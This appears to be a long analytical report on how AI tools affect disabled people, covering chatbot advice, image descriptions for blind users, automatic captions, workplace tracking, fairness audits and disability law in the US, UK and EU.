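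The workers valued clear, private answers that didn't judge them, and five of them had nobody else to ask. The counsellor was thinking instead about what would happen when they followed the advice. The study didn't follow anyone back to work, so it doesn't show who was right. It also compared GPT-4 with a graduate student, which is a weaker test than comparing it with a trained coach. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may give more specific advice.

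*NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a tool that requires less of autistic people by using language models to help non-autistic people understand autistic expression and how their own behaviour affects a conversation.

### Descriptions that a blind user can't check

A blind person who asks an AI what a photo shows usually can't check the answer against the photo. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind or low-vision people an app that used GPT-4o to describe photos and answer follow-up questions. The participants each kept a diary for two weeks in late 2024, producing 551 entries in total. The researchers then checked the app's answers against the photos to measure how often they were wrong.

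| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| First descriptions with no invented details | 91.8% |
| Follow-up questions answered incorrectly | 22.2% |
| Follow-up questions the app declined to answer | 10.8% |
| Answers about text and graphics with at least one invented detail | 34.6% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.76 |

The first descriptions were much better than those from an older captioning system that the same team had tested, which got only about 32% fully right. The follow-up answers were riskier, partly because the errors were subtle. The app gave wrong cooking times, addresses and medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, but some still used it to identify medicines.

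Users tended to give low ratings when they could tell that an answer was wrong. One participant gave the lowest satisfaction score after the app misread an airline seat number and caused confusion during boarding. A user might never discover that the app had given a wrong dose, so high ratings are poor evidence of accuracy.

All 20 participants owned iPhones and 18 lived in the United States. All had already used similar apps, so the study included no beginners, who may not know the common mistakes. Newer models probably read labels better, but a user still can't tell which answer is wrong.

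Blind users have developed their own ways to check AI-generated image descriptions. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) lists touching or smelling the object, retaking the photo from another angle and running it through a second app, among others. For important tasks, people often ask someone who can see. *Say It My Way* (2026) reports that participants checked text less often than descriptions or the location of objects. If that habit is widespread, blind users check least when reading text, a task in which Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found many errors.

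A second app helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two apps answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether milk is out of date, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and only about 6% of the answers they agree on are wrong (0.04 ÷ 0.68). If they always make the same errors, for example because the photo is blurred, they always agree and are still wrong 20% of the time. It therefore makes sense to retake the photo as well as switch apps.

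Some users also blame themselves. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes participants who wouldn't fully trust AI about medicine but often blamed smaller errors on their own camera angle or lighting. The app hadn't told them whether the photo or the model caused the error. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), one person caught a wrong measurement because they already knew the subject. Someone asking about an unfamiliar object usually can't check the answer this way.

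Better interfaces could make it easier for people to doubt AI image descriptions. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, which lets people explore an image in layers by touch. Blind participants were more sceptical of AI errors when they used it than when they read AI captions.

Image description can also help people hide a disability. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom used AI to hide their blindness from clients. One had clients who "don't even know that I'm blind". Another had AI reformat his code to look like a sighted developer's. The secrecy was reasonable, because clients had ended contracts within days of learning about a worker's visual disability. It protected the workers' income, but it also let clients go on believing that blind people can't do the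 job.

### Automatic captions and human interpreters

Automatic captions have a similar weakness, because a deaf viewer often can't tell that a fluent caption is wrong. Commercial services have an error rate of just under 5% on typical speech, at which a 50-minute lecture at 130 words a minute would contain about 300 wrong words. Errors probably cluster in names and technical terms, which may be the words a student most needs. According to UConn's *Automatic Captions in Kaltura*, the university left such captions off by default until accuracy improved, and it still requires staff to check them, particularly for specialised vocabulary, names and formulas.

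Some universities supplement automatic captions with human help. In *Automatic captions in Re/Play are now active*, the University of Bristol told students in 2022 that its automatic captions weren't designed for those who need captions to study, and sent them to disability services. UC Davis adds machine captions to every uploaded video but keeps professional captioning for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. This division seems right, since rough captions help many people and cost little, while students who depend on captions get a reliable version, though they have to disclose a disability to get it.

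Even perfect captions don't give every Deaf person access. English is a second language for many Deaf people, according to PDX A11Y UX's *Captions Are Still English* (2026), the notice for a talk by Deaf education teacher Shannon Eagen. Organisations that treat English captions as complete access assume that everyone reads English comfortably. Eagen's alternative includes a survey with American Sign Language videos beside the questions and answer choices.

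Replacing human interpreters is one of the harms that Wang and colleagues listed as specific to disability. *Apple swapped his sign language interpreters for iPads* (Romero, 2026) describes a Deaf employee who is suing Apple over the change and whose sales were reportedly "outstanding" after live interpreters returned. An iPad can connect someone to a remote human interpreter, so the case concerns the loss of interpreters in the room and isn't necessarily about AI. It is still relevant because automatic signing would give employers a cheaper substitute for interpreters.

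### Whether to tell a system about a disability

Many systems work better, in principle, when they have information about a person's disability. But disclosing a disability carries risks, and people often have to decide whether to do so without knowing how the system will use the information.

| System | Risk of disclosing | Risk of not disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot giving advice | Advice based on a stereotype | Advice that assumes a neurotypical user |
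| Software tracking work | The employer has a record of a condition | Breaks and slow days look like poor work |
| Software sorting accommodation requests | An unusual condition may not fit the form | No accommodation |

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), whose title refers to the coldly logical *Star Trek* character, examined stereotypes in chatbots' advice. It compared language models' recommendations with and without a mention of autism and found differences. The researchers also showed examples to 11 autistic people.

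In the workplace study, two of the 11 participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. Its advice still favoured neurotypical behaviour, though less than before. One answer suggested telling the employer about the diagnosis, which can be risky. Telling a chatbot about a diagnosis therefore seems to change its advice without reliably improving it.

Privacy complicates the decision to confide in a chatbot. A composite character in the 2025 diary study talked to ChatGPT about low moods because university staff might have had to report the conversation. A chatbot can feel like the safest option, but it also keeps a record, and one author worried that someone could break into OpenAI and extract chat histories.

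### Tracking, bans and accommodation requests

Workplace tracking can penalise disabled people without using any medical information. Suppose an employee completes 20 tasks a month for eight months, then takes four months of medical leave. If software divides the 160 tasks by 12 months instead of the eight worked, it reports about 13 a month and ranks the employee below a colleague who steadily completes 15. Software that counts only typing and clicking as work makes a similar error when someone listens to long documents through a screen reader.

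*Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a stronger allegation from a current lawsuit, in which 26 former employees accuse Meta of using AI-powered software to target people with medical conditions for layoffs. No court has yet upheld the accusation. Evidence about the software's inputs will matter because a measure like the one above could have produced the same pattern.

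Disputing a computer log may do little to help an employee. In an earlier case described by SHRM, an American human resources association, an Amazon call-centre worker complained that the computer had recorded his breaks incorrectly. His supervisor investigated and found that he often used a status setting that sent late calls to colleagues. He admitted this. Amazon dismissed him, and he lost his disability claim. He had never followed the supervisor's advice to ask HR for an accommodation, and his doctor conceded that earlier requests lacked detail. The case is weak evidence against tracking, but it shows that a disability claim can depend heavily on whether and how the employee asked for an accommodation.

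Some US Labor Department employees have waited months or longer for decisions on accommodations, according to *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees* (Heckman, 2026). The department is considering AI that would sort the requests and flag missing documents. Sorting requests faster and finding missing forms earlier could help people who are waiting. But software that checks for a diagnosis would probably flag Nadia, the hypothetical bookkeeper whose doctor has recorded only "joint pain". The department should call people whose requests are flagged and measure how often flags delay those whose conditions are hard to document.

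More than 200 disabled corporate employees at Amazon have complained about automation in accommodation decisions. HR Grapevine's *'Systemic discrimination'* (2025) reports that their 33-page letter describes denials through "automated" or "semi-automated" systems. It is unclear how much a person decided in the "semi-automated" cases. In an employee survey reported by Fortune (2025), more than 71% of disabled respondents said Amazon had denied or failed to meet most of their accommodation requests. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and the survey can't separate the effects of software and strict policy. Amazon has denied designing the system to make people resign.

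Employers can also withhold tools that disabled workers depend on. Romero's *Therapist sues UPMC, alleges year of failed disability accommodations* (2026) describes a therapist who says he never received the note-taking tools he needed for his job. A general ban on AI could similarly affect a worker with dyslexia who uses a chatbot to check spelling, or a blind developer who uses one to describe diagrams.

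Employers have good reasons for some bans on AI tools, such as stopping therapists from pasting patients' notes into a public chatbot. An approved tool that keeps data inside the organisation would usually meet that concern while preserving access. If an employer bans all AI tools and grants exceptions, disabled workers have to disclose their disability to keep using tools they may already have been using privately. The evidence for this harm is indirect, since the studies document reliance on AI and not what happened after a ban.

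### Ingenuity and its costs

There is a strong case for seeing these practices as ingenuity. Users found solutions without waiting for a diagnosis, a budget or a manager's permission, and often they would otherwise have had no help. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a late-2025 study in which workers with ADHD, autism or dyslexia were 25% more satisfied with AI assistants than neurotypical workers. Satisfaction is weak evidence of quality, as the photo app showed, but people are well placed to judge whether a tool saves them energy. Glazko, Cha and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to decide when neurodivergent people may use AI and instead make it safer and more accessible.

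The same eight authors also make the opposing argument, that AI use puts the "burden of adaptation" on the user. Prompting the tool, checking its output and hiding its use take work, and checking is hardest when someone most needs help. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023) describes a researcher with brain fog who asked a chatbot to summarise a paper. The summary wrongly suggested consulting caregivers instead of chronically ill people. The researcher noticed the error only because they already knew the paper well.

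Private workarounds also hide the problem from those who could fix it. All 11 autistic workers in the 2024 study had struggled with unclear instructions. Suppose a chatbot saves one of them 30 minutes of worrying over an email but takes 10 minutes to prompt and 10 to check. The worker saves only 10 minutes, and the next email is just as vague. If the manager spent five minutes writing clearer instructions, the worker would save the full 30, and so might several colleagues who never mentioned a problem.

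The argument about shifted burdens is a convincing criticism of employers and institutions, but it isn't a good reason to take the tools away. An autistic employee with an unhelpful manager is better off with a chatbot today. The employer is still responsible for the instructions, and shouldn't treat the employee's success with a chatbot as proof that they were clear. The four participants who were happy with a current or past job all mentioned flexible schedules, a choice of working environment, and supervisors or HR staff who were open to accommodating them.

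## Equal error rates, individual accommodation and control by disabled people

A chatbot can help one worker interpret a manager's vague emails, but the emails stay vague for everyone else. Other remedies change the system or the institution that runs it. An auditor can compare how a system treats disabled and non-disabled people and press its owner to eliminate any disparity. The owner can accommodate someone the system excludes, or give disabled people control over what the system does and whether it exists.

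### An audit that shows no problem

Suppose an employer uses a set of short computer games to screen 400 applicants, 20 of them disabled. Of the other 380, 95 pass, or 25%. If 5 of the 20 disabled applicants pass, their rate is also 25%, and an audit of pass rates shows no problem.

Two of the 20 are blind, though, and both fail because one game consists of pictures that their screen readers can't describe. The average hides this because 5 of the other 18 disabled applicants pass (28%), slightly more than the non-disabled rate. Disabilities vary so much that success in one part of the group easily offsets exclusion in another. Separate figures for blind applicants wouldn't be enough to show the fault either, since two people with a 25% chance of passing would both fail 56% of the time (0.75²). An auditor who tried the game with a screen reader would find the fault in minutes.

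Now suppose only 3 of the 20 pass, a rate of 15%. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is generally evidence of discrimination. The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic origin but not disability. New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools also omits disability.

An employer can still use the same calculation. The ratio of the pass rates is 15% ÷ 25% = 0.6, well below 0.8. But even if the games were fair, giving each disabled applicant a 25% chance of passing, 3 or fewer would pass about 23% of the time. The table also covers a case where the games halve disabled applicants' chances to 12.5%.

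| Disabled applicants who pass | Ratio to the 25% rate | Chance of this few or fewer if the games are fair | Chance of this few or fewer if the games halve their chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 0.8 | 41% | 90% |
| 3 of 20 | 0.6 | 23% | 77% |
| 2 of 20 | 0.4 | 9% | 54% |
| 1 of 20 | 0.2 | 2% | 27% |

Here a ratio below four-fifths means 3 passes or fewer. An auditor using that threshold would wrongly flag nearly a quarter of fair tests and miss nearly a quarter of the tests that halve people's chances of passing. An auditor who wants less than a 5% risk of a false alarm would flag a test only if at most one person passed, and would miss 73% of the tests that halve people's chances.

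More applicants would help a great deal. If ten such employers combined their figures and 30 of 200 disabled applicants passed, chance alone would produce a result that low less than once in 1,000 audits. Even then, the combined figures could hide the effect of the picture game.

### Choosing which errors to equalise

A test can also pass each group at the same rate and still make more mistakes about one of them. Suppose 40% of each group could do the job well, and the test gives these results.

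| | 20 disabled applicants | 380 other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 (25%) | 95 (25%) |
| Suitable people wrongly rejected | 5 of 8 (63%) | 76 of 152 (50%) |
| Passes that went to suitable people | 3 of 5 (60%) | 76 of 95 (80%) |

The pass rates match, but the test wrongly rejects a larger share of suitable disabled applicants than of suitable non-disabled ones. An auditor could address this directly by equalising the error rate in the second row. However, there are only eight suitable disabled applicants, so passing one more would cut their error rate from 63% to 50% and erase the difference. The employer also can't calculate this row from its records, which don't cover what happened to the people it rejected.

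Equalising everything is usually impossible. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to a formula that links the kinds of error:

share of unsuitable people who pass = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who are suitable, r is the share of people passed who are suitable, and m is the share of suitable people wrongly rejected. If p differs between two groups while r and m are the same, the left side must differ too. The same applies to fraud scores. Families with complicated benefits may receive more overpayments, in which case no imperfect score can give them the same figures as everyone else on every measure. Someone has to decide which mistake matters most, which is probably a wrongful rejection for a job applicant and a wrongful investigation for a benefit claimant.

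The best argument for group measures is that they don't depend on anyone complaining. An applicant sees only their own rejection, but a supplier with 400,000 results can detect a pattern and correct it, as the developers of one hiring test did for applicants with dyslexia, ADHD and colour blindness.

### Who has to reveal a disability

Group measures depend on data about who is disabled, and this is their weakest point. *Disability data futures* (Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues, 2024) describes how poor the existing data are. Most official measures of disability are based on how well people function, and so miss many people with long COVID, other chronic conditions or psychiatric disabilities. Of 30 nationally representative US government surveys, none had a protocol for making its data collection accessible to disabled people.

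The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. It allows developers and users of any AI system, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as health records to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

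These are sensible protections, but the ban on sharing makes it hard to overcome small sample sizes. Ten employers with 20 disabled applicants each couldn't pool the individual records, though they could perhaps share totals. The permission also doesn't oblige anyone to check for bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the new text leaves bias checks outside the high-risk category to organisations' discretion.

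### The American rule against screening someone out

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bars employers from using a test or criterion that screens out, or tends to screen out, "an individual with a disability" unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Screening out one person can violate this rule, so the two blind applicants may have a claim over the picture game even when 5 of 20 disabled applicants pass.

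If one of them applied to be a bookkeeper, a court would first ask whether the game excluded her because of her blindness. The employer would then have to show that it measures something the job requires. Sorting pictures might be necessary for someone who checks product photographs, but it is unlikely to be necessary for a bookkeeper. Even a job-related test can be unlawful if a reasonable accommodation would let her show that she can do the work. An employer can refuse an accommodation that would cause it undue hardship, which depends on its size and resources. Another part of the Act requires employers to choose tests that measure the intended skill rather than an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills.

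In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published guidance on how these rules apply to hiring software. The commission gave the example of a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment and so screens out a person who stopped work for medical treatment. It warned that a supplier's efforts to remove bias against disabled people in general can't guarantee a fair result for each disabled person, because disabilities differ so much. It also encouraged employers to tell applicants what a tool measures, how it does so and how to ask for an accommodation.

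The commission took the guidance off its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. The Act didn't change, and applicants can still sue under it, but they lost a plain official explanation of how an existing rule applies to new software. The loss matters most to people without lawyers and to small employers who were trying to comply.

### The British duty of reasonable adjustment

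The Equality Act 2010 requires British employers to make reasonable adjustments when one of their practices puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage. Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied to train as a government lawyer and had to take an online multiple-choice test of judgement. She asked to write short answers instead. The recruiters refused, and she failed. In 2017 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a ruling in her favour. The employer was entitled to test applicants' judgement, but it could have done so in a way that didn't disadvantage her.

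Brookes won because she knew what the test involved and asked for something specific. A British employer generally has no duty to make adjustments if it doesn't know, and couldn't reasonably be expected to know, that an applicant is disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage. An applicant who hides a condition for fear of prejudice therefore loses much of this protection.

Organisations that serve the public, such as banks and benefits offices, have a broader duty to anticipate what disabled people will need before any particular person asks. A bank that introduces a face check, for example, should already have another way to verify customers who can't blink. This duty suits automated systems better than waiting for requests does, because designers make the important choices months before a customer arrives.

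### What the EU has enacted and postponed

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including many systems for hiring, education and access to essential public services. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It did so partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard by then.

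| Provision | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, and AI that exploits a disability to cause significant harm | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 4a | Allows sensitive data in bias checks | Since late July 2026 |
| Article 50(3) | Requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition or sort them into categories by their biometric data | Since 2 August 2026 |
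| Article 16(l) | Requires makers of high-risk systems to follow existing EU accessibility law | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Article 26 | Requires organisations to tell people that a high-risk system is judging them | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Article 86 | Gives people a right to an explanation of a harmful decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 isn't in the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant who demanded an explanation today would probably have to argue that this right already applies.

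The high-risk rules won't apply to hiring software put on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers update software constantly, so much will depend on which changes regulators count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the French family-benefits score counts as high-risk, claimants could wait almost four more years for these protections.

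The accessibility rule is also narrower than it sounds. The law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *EU AI Act* explains that it applies only to systems already covered by EU accessibility law, for example in consumer banking, online shopping and self-service terminals. A bank's identity check would probably be covered, but a private employer's picture game might not be. While the law was being drafted, the European Disability Forum asked for accessibility regardless of risk level in *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems*. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose passenger can't operate the controls meant for human oversight. Legislators chose the narrower rule, which spares small developers some expense but leaves out products that disabled people use every day.

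### Accommodation for people who don't know a system judged them

People can ask for an accommodation only if they know they need one. The plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday could list their rejections, but they couldn't see which employers had turned on the features they were challenging. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't contest unfair or mistaken decisions when they can't see how an algorithm made them.

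Notice is only the first thing that has to go right. Imagine 100 disabled applicants whom an automated test would wrongly reject. Half of them learn that software will judge them, 60% of those realise that it will misjudge them, half of those are willing to tell the employer, and the employer helps 80% of those who ask. The number who get a fair chance is

100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12

| Change to the process | Applicants helped (of 100) |
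|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Tell everyone that software will judge them | 24 |
| Also explain what it measures, so that 90% recognise the problem | 36 |
| Also let anyone choose another test without giving a reason | 72 |

The percentages are invented, and the last row assumes that everyone who recognises the problem takes the other test. The order of the steps is realistic, though, and it shows a gap in the EU's approach. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations must inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but they don't have to describe what an applicant with a tremor or a stutter would most want to know, such as whether the system scores speed. The withdrawn American guidance recommended giving applicants that information.

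Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* describes the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The explanation comes after the decision, when the job may have gone to someone else, but it could still help the applicant prepare for the next application or give a lawyer a starting point.

Employers can object that letting everyone choose a test is expensive and makes scores hard to compare. If one version is easier, applicants will find out and pick it. This objection is fair when a test is tightly timed, because extra time would help almost anyone, but it is much weaker if the employer can drop the time limit or use a work sample instead. Surveys of employers by the Job Accommodation Network, an American advisory service, have repeatedly found that about half of workplace accommodations cost nothing.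 However, those employers had contacted the service for advice, so they may not be typical, and a second version of a validated test would certainly cost something.

The more serious difficulty is that an accommodation solves the problem for only one person, and the next blind applicant meets the same pictures. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, addresses this with two duties. Reasonable accommodation is for an individual who needs a change, while accessibility is for groups, and governments and organisations should provide it in advance. The convention also requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through their organisations, on decisions that concern them. The EU, Britain and Australia are bound by it. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it.

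### Fairness and power

Suppose the employer fixes the picture game, the error rates match and every applicant can get an accommodation. The employer still decides that games measure merit, the supplier still keeps the recordings, and an applicant who dislikes the arrangement can only go without the job. Bennett and Keyes had this kind of situation in mind when they argued that fairness leaves power untouched. They drew on work by Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a scholar of data ethics, who identified four limits of fairness:

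- It tries to raise the position of disadvantaged people without considering what more powerful people would have to give up.
- It needs clearly defined traits, which disability rarely offers.
- It usually deals with one identity at a time, although a disabled Black woman may face a problem that neither disabled people in general nor Black people in general share.
- It concentrates on particular goods, such as jobs, and misses standards of normal behaviour that follow a person from school to work to the doctor's surgery.

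Electronic tracking of home carers, though not an example they use, illustrates a problem that equal error rates would not fix. An app that recorded every visit perfectly would still log a disabled person's movements whenever their carer went out with them.

Bennett and Keyes extend the argument to software that describes the world to blind people. An ordinary fairness check would show that object recognition is less accurate on household items from poorer and non-Western homes. They also worry that the software can move judgement from the user to an expensive commercial product, present sight as the superior sense and make surveillance technology look benevolent.

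This example also shows where the argument is weakest. The apps can do things a white cane can't, such as read a medicine label, and many blind people choose them knowing their faults. If developers withheld the apps because the police might use similar software, blind people would lose a useful tool and the police would probably lose nothing. Bennett and Keyes call it "highly dangerous" to centre the discussion on fairness, but they also accept that fairness is an improvement over inaction, which is the more convincing position. An applicant with rent to pay benefits from a test that works now, and fixing the test doesn't prevent anyone from asking later why the employer uses games.

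Their case for justice also gives no way to measure it. An auditor can report that a test wrongly rejects 63% of suitable disabled applicants, and a regulator can order the employer to reduce that figure. A demand to "redistribute power" is harder to enforce until someone specifies who gets to decide what.

### What changes when disabled people lead the work

*Cripping AI* comes closer to specifying it. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed, and to crip a technology is to expose its assumptions about normal bodies and redesign it around disabled lives. The paper calls for examining who gets to define disability, treating disabled people's knowledge as expertise, and counting the work that access requires of them.

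Sign language technology is the clearest example. Inventors have repeatedly promoted gloves that capture handshapes and turn them into English. Deaf people objected that signing also uses the face, the body and the space around the signer. Later systems often learn from recordings of interpreters, many of whom are hearing. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% could fully understand the interpreting on television, partly because hearing interpreters tended to follow Chinese grammar. A system could therefore score highly when tested against such recordings and still be nearly useless to deaf signers.

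User feedback may not reveal the problem. The deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder points out that many deaf people are so used to poor interpreting that they may treat a signing avatar as one more style to put up with. *Cripping AI* recommends evaluation teams that combine experience of deafness with expertise in linguistics and interpreting, and tests based on real situations such as watching the news.

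Leadership by people who stutter has already changed the data used in stuttering research. They chose to record unscripted conversations and voice commands because that is how they most often use speech technology. When people who stutter reviewed a widely used data set, they disagreed with the labels on more than a quarter of the clips. They noticed breathing, tone and pace, whereas other annotators tended to rely on rigid rules or obvious sounds. This is evidence that who labels the data matters, but it doesn't yet show that the new labels produce a better recogniser. Showing that would require training the same model on each set of labels and comparing the results.

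The proposal has practical difficulties, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Not every disabled person accepts the word "crip". None of the four researchers identifies as deaf, blind or a signer, although one has experience of stuttering. The framework doesn't cover governance, including who would settle disputes between a community and a company. Listening to and labelling recordings of one's own stutter can also be distressing.

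Scale is the strongest objection to control by disabled people. Indonesia alone would have more than 500 sign languages if every regional and urban variety had its own name, and no developer can assemble a team for each. Disabled people also disagree with one another, as the annotators of ableist sentences did, so a panel of six can't speak for everyone. A company can reasonably argue that one model serving a billion users is affordable only because the company doesn't negotiate with each community. But it could pay disabled people to choose the tasks and review the labels in areas where its model is known to fail, which is a much smaller job.

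### Control over data

Disability data justice, as Bonnielin Swenor describes it, means that disabled people take part in every phase of data work, from deciding what to collect to publishing the results. Denis Newman-Griffis and colleagues apply the same idea to records. Newman-Griffis imagines a medical record that patients, clinicians and others in a patient's life write together. AI would help organise the entries but preserve disagreements between them.

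Such a record for Nadia, the hypothetical bookkeeper, might contain her doctor's note of "joint pain" next to her own account of the weeks when she can't climb the stairs. Software that used both would be less likely to find nothing wrong, but a benefits agency would still have to reconcile the two accounts to make a decision.

Privacy is the obvious objection, because a fuller record exposes more if it leaks or an insurer gets access. Letting patients decide who sees each part could reduce this danger, but they would find it hard to refuse when a benefit depends on agreeing. The chapter presents the visions of four disabled or neurodivergent researchers and advocates, not a report on a system in use. They point to patient portals and AI-assisted note-taking as steps towards such a system.

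### Declining to build

Bennett and Keyes include withholding a system among the options, and institutions sometimes do this. HireVue dropped facial analysis from its assessments, Vanderbilt University switched off its AI-writing detector, and the EU banned most emotion recognition at work.

Refusing an automated system makes most sense when better accuracy wouldn't fix the problem. In hiring, for example, more accurate emotion recognition would intrude further on applicants' privacy. The case for refusal is even stronger when the people affected can't opt out.

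The harm done by refusing a system depends on what remains in place. Without software, people still judge job applicants, and often badly. A ban on automatic captions would leave many meetings with no captions, because few organisers would pay a human captioner. Refusals are also hard to sustain. A coalition of disabled people's groups can't stop a foreign supplier from selling a tool, and an agency can come back with another version.

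That happened in Australia, where the government dropped independent assessments in 2021 after disabled people opposed them but now plans to compute budgets from 2027. It consulted disabled people about the new rules, but it alone decided whether to use a formula.
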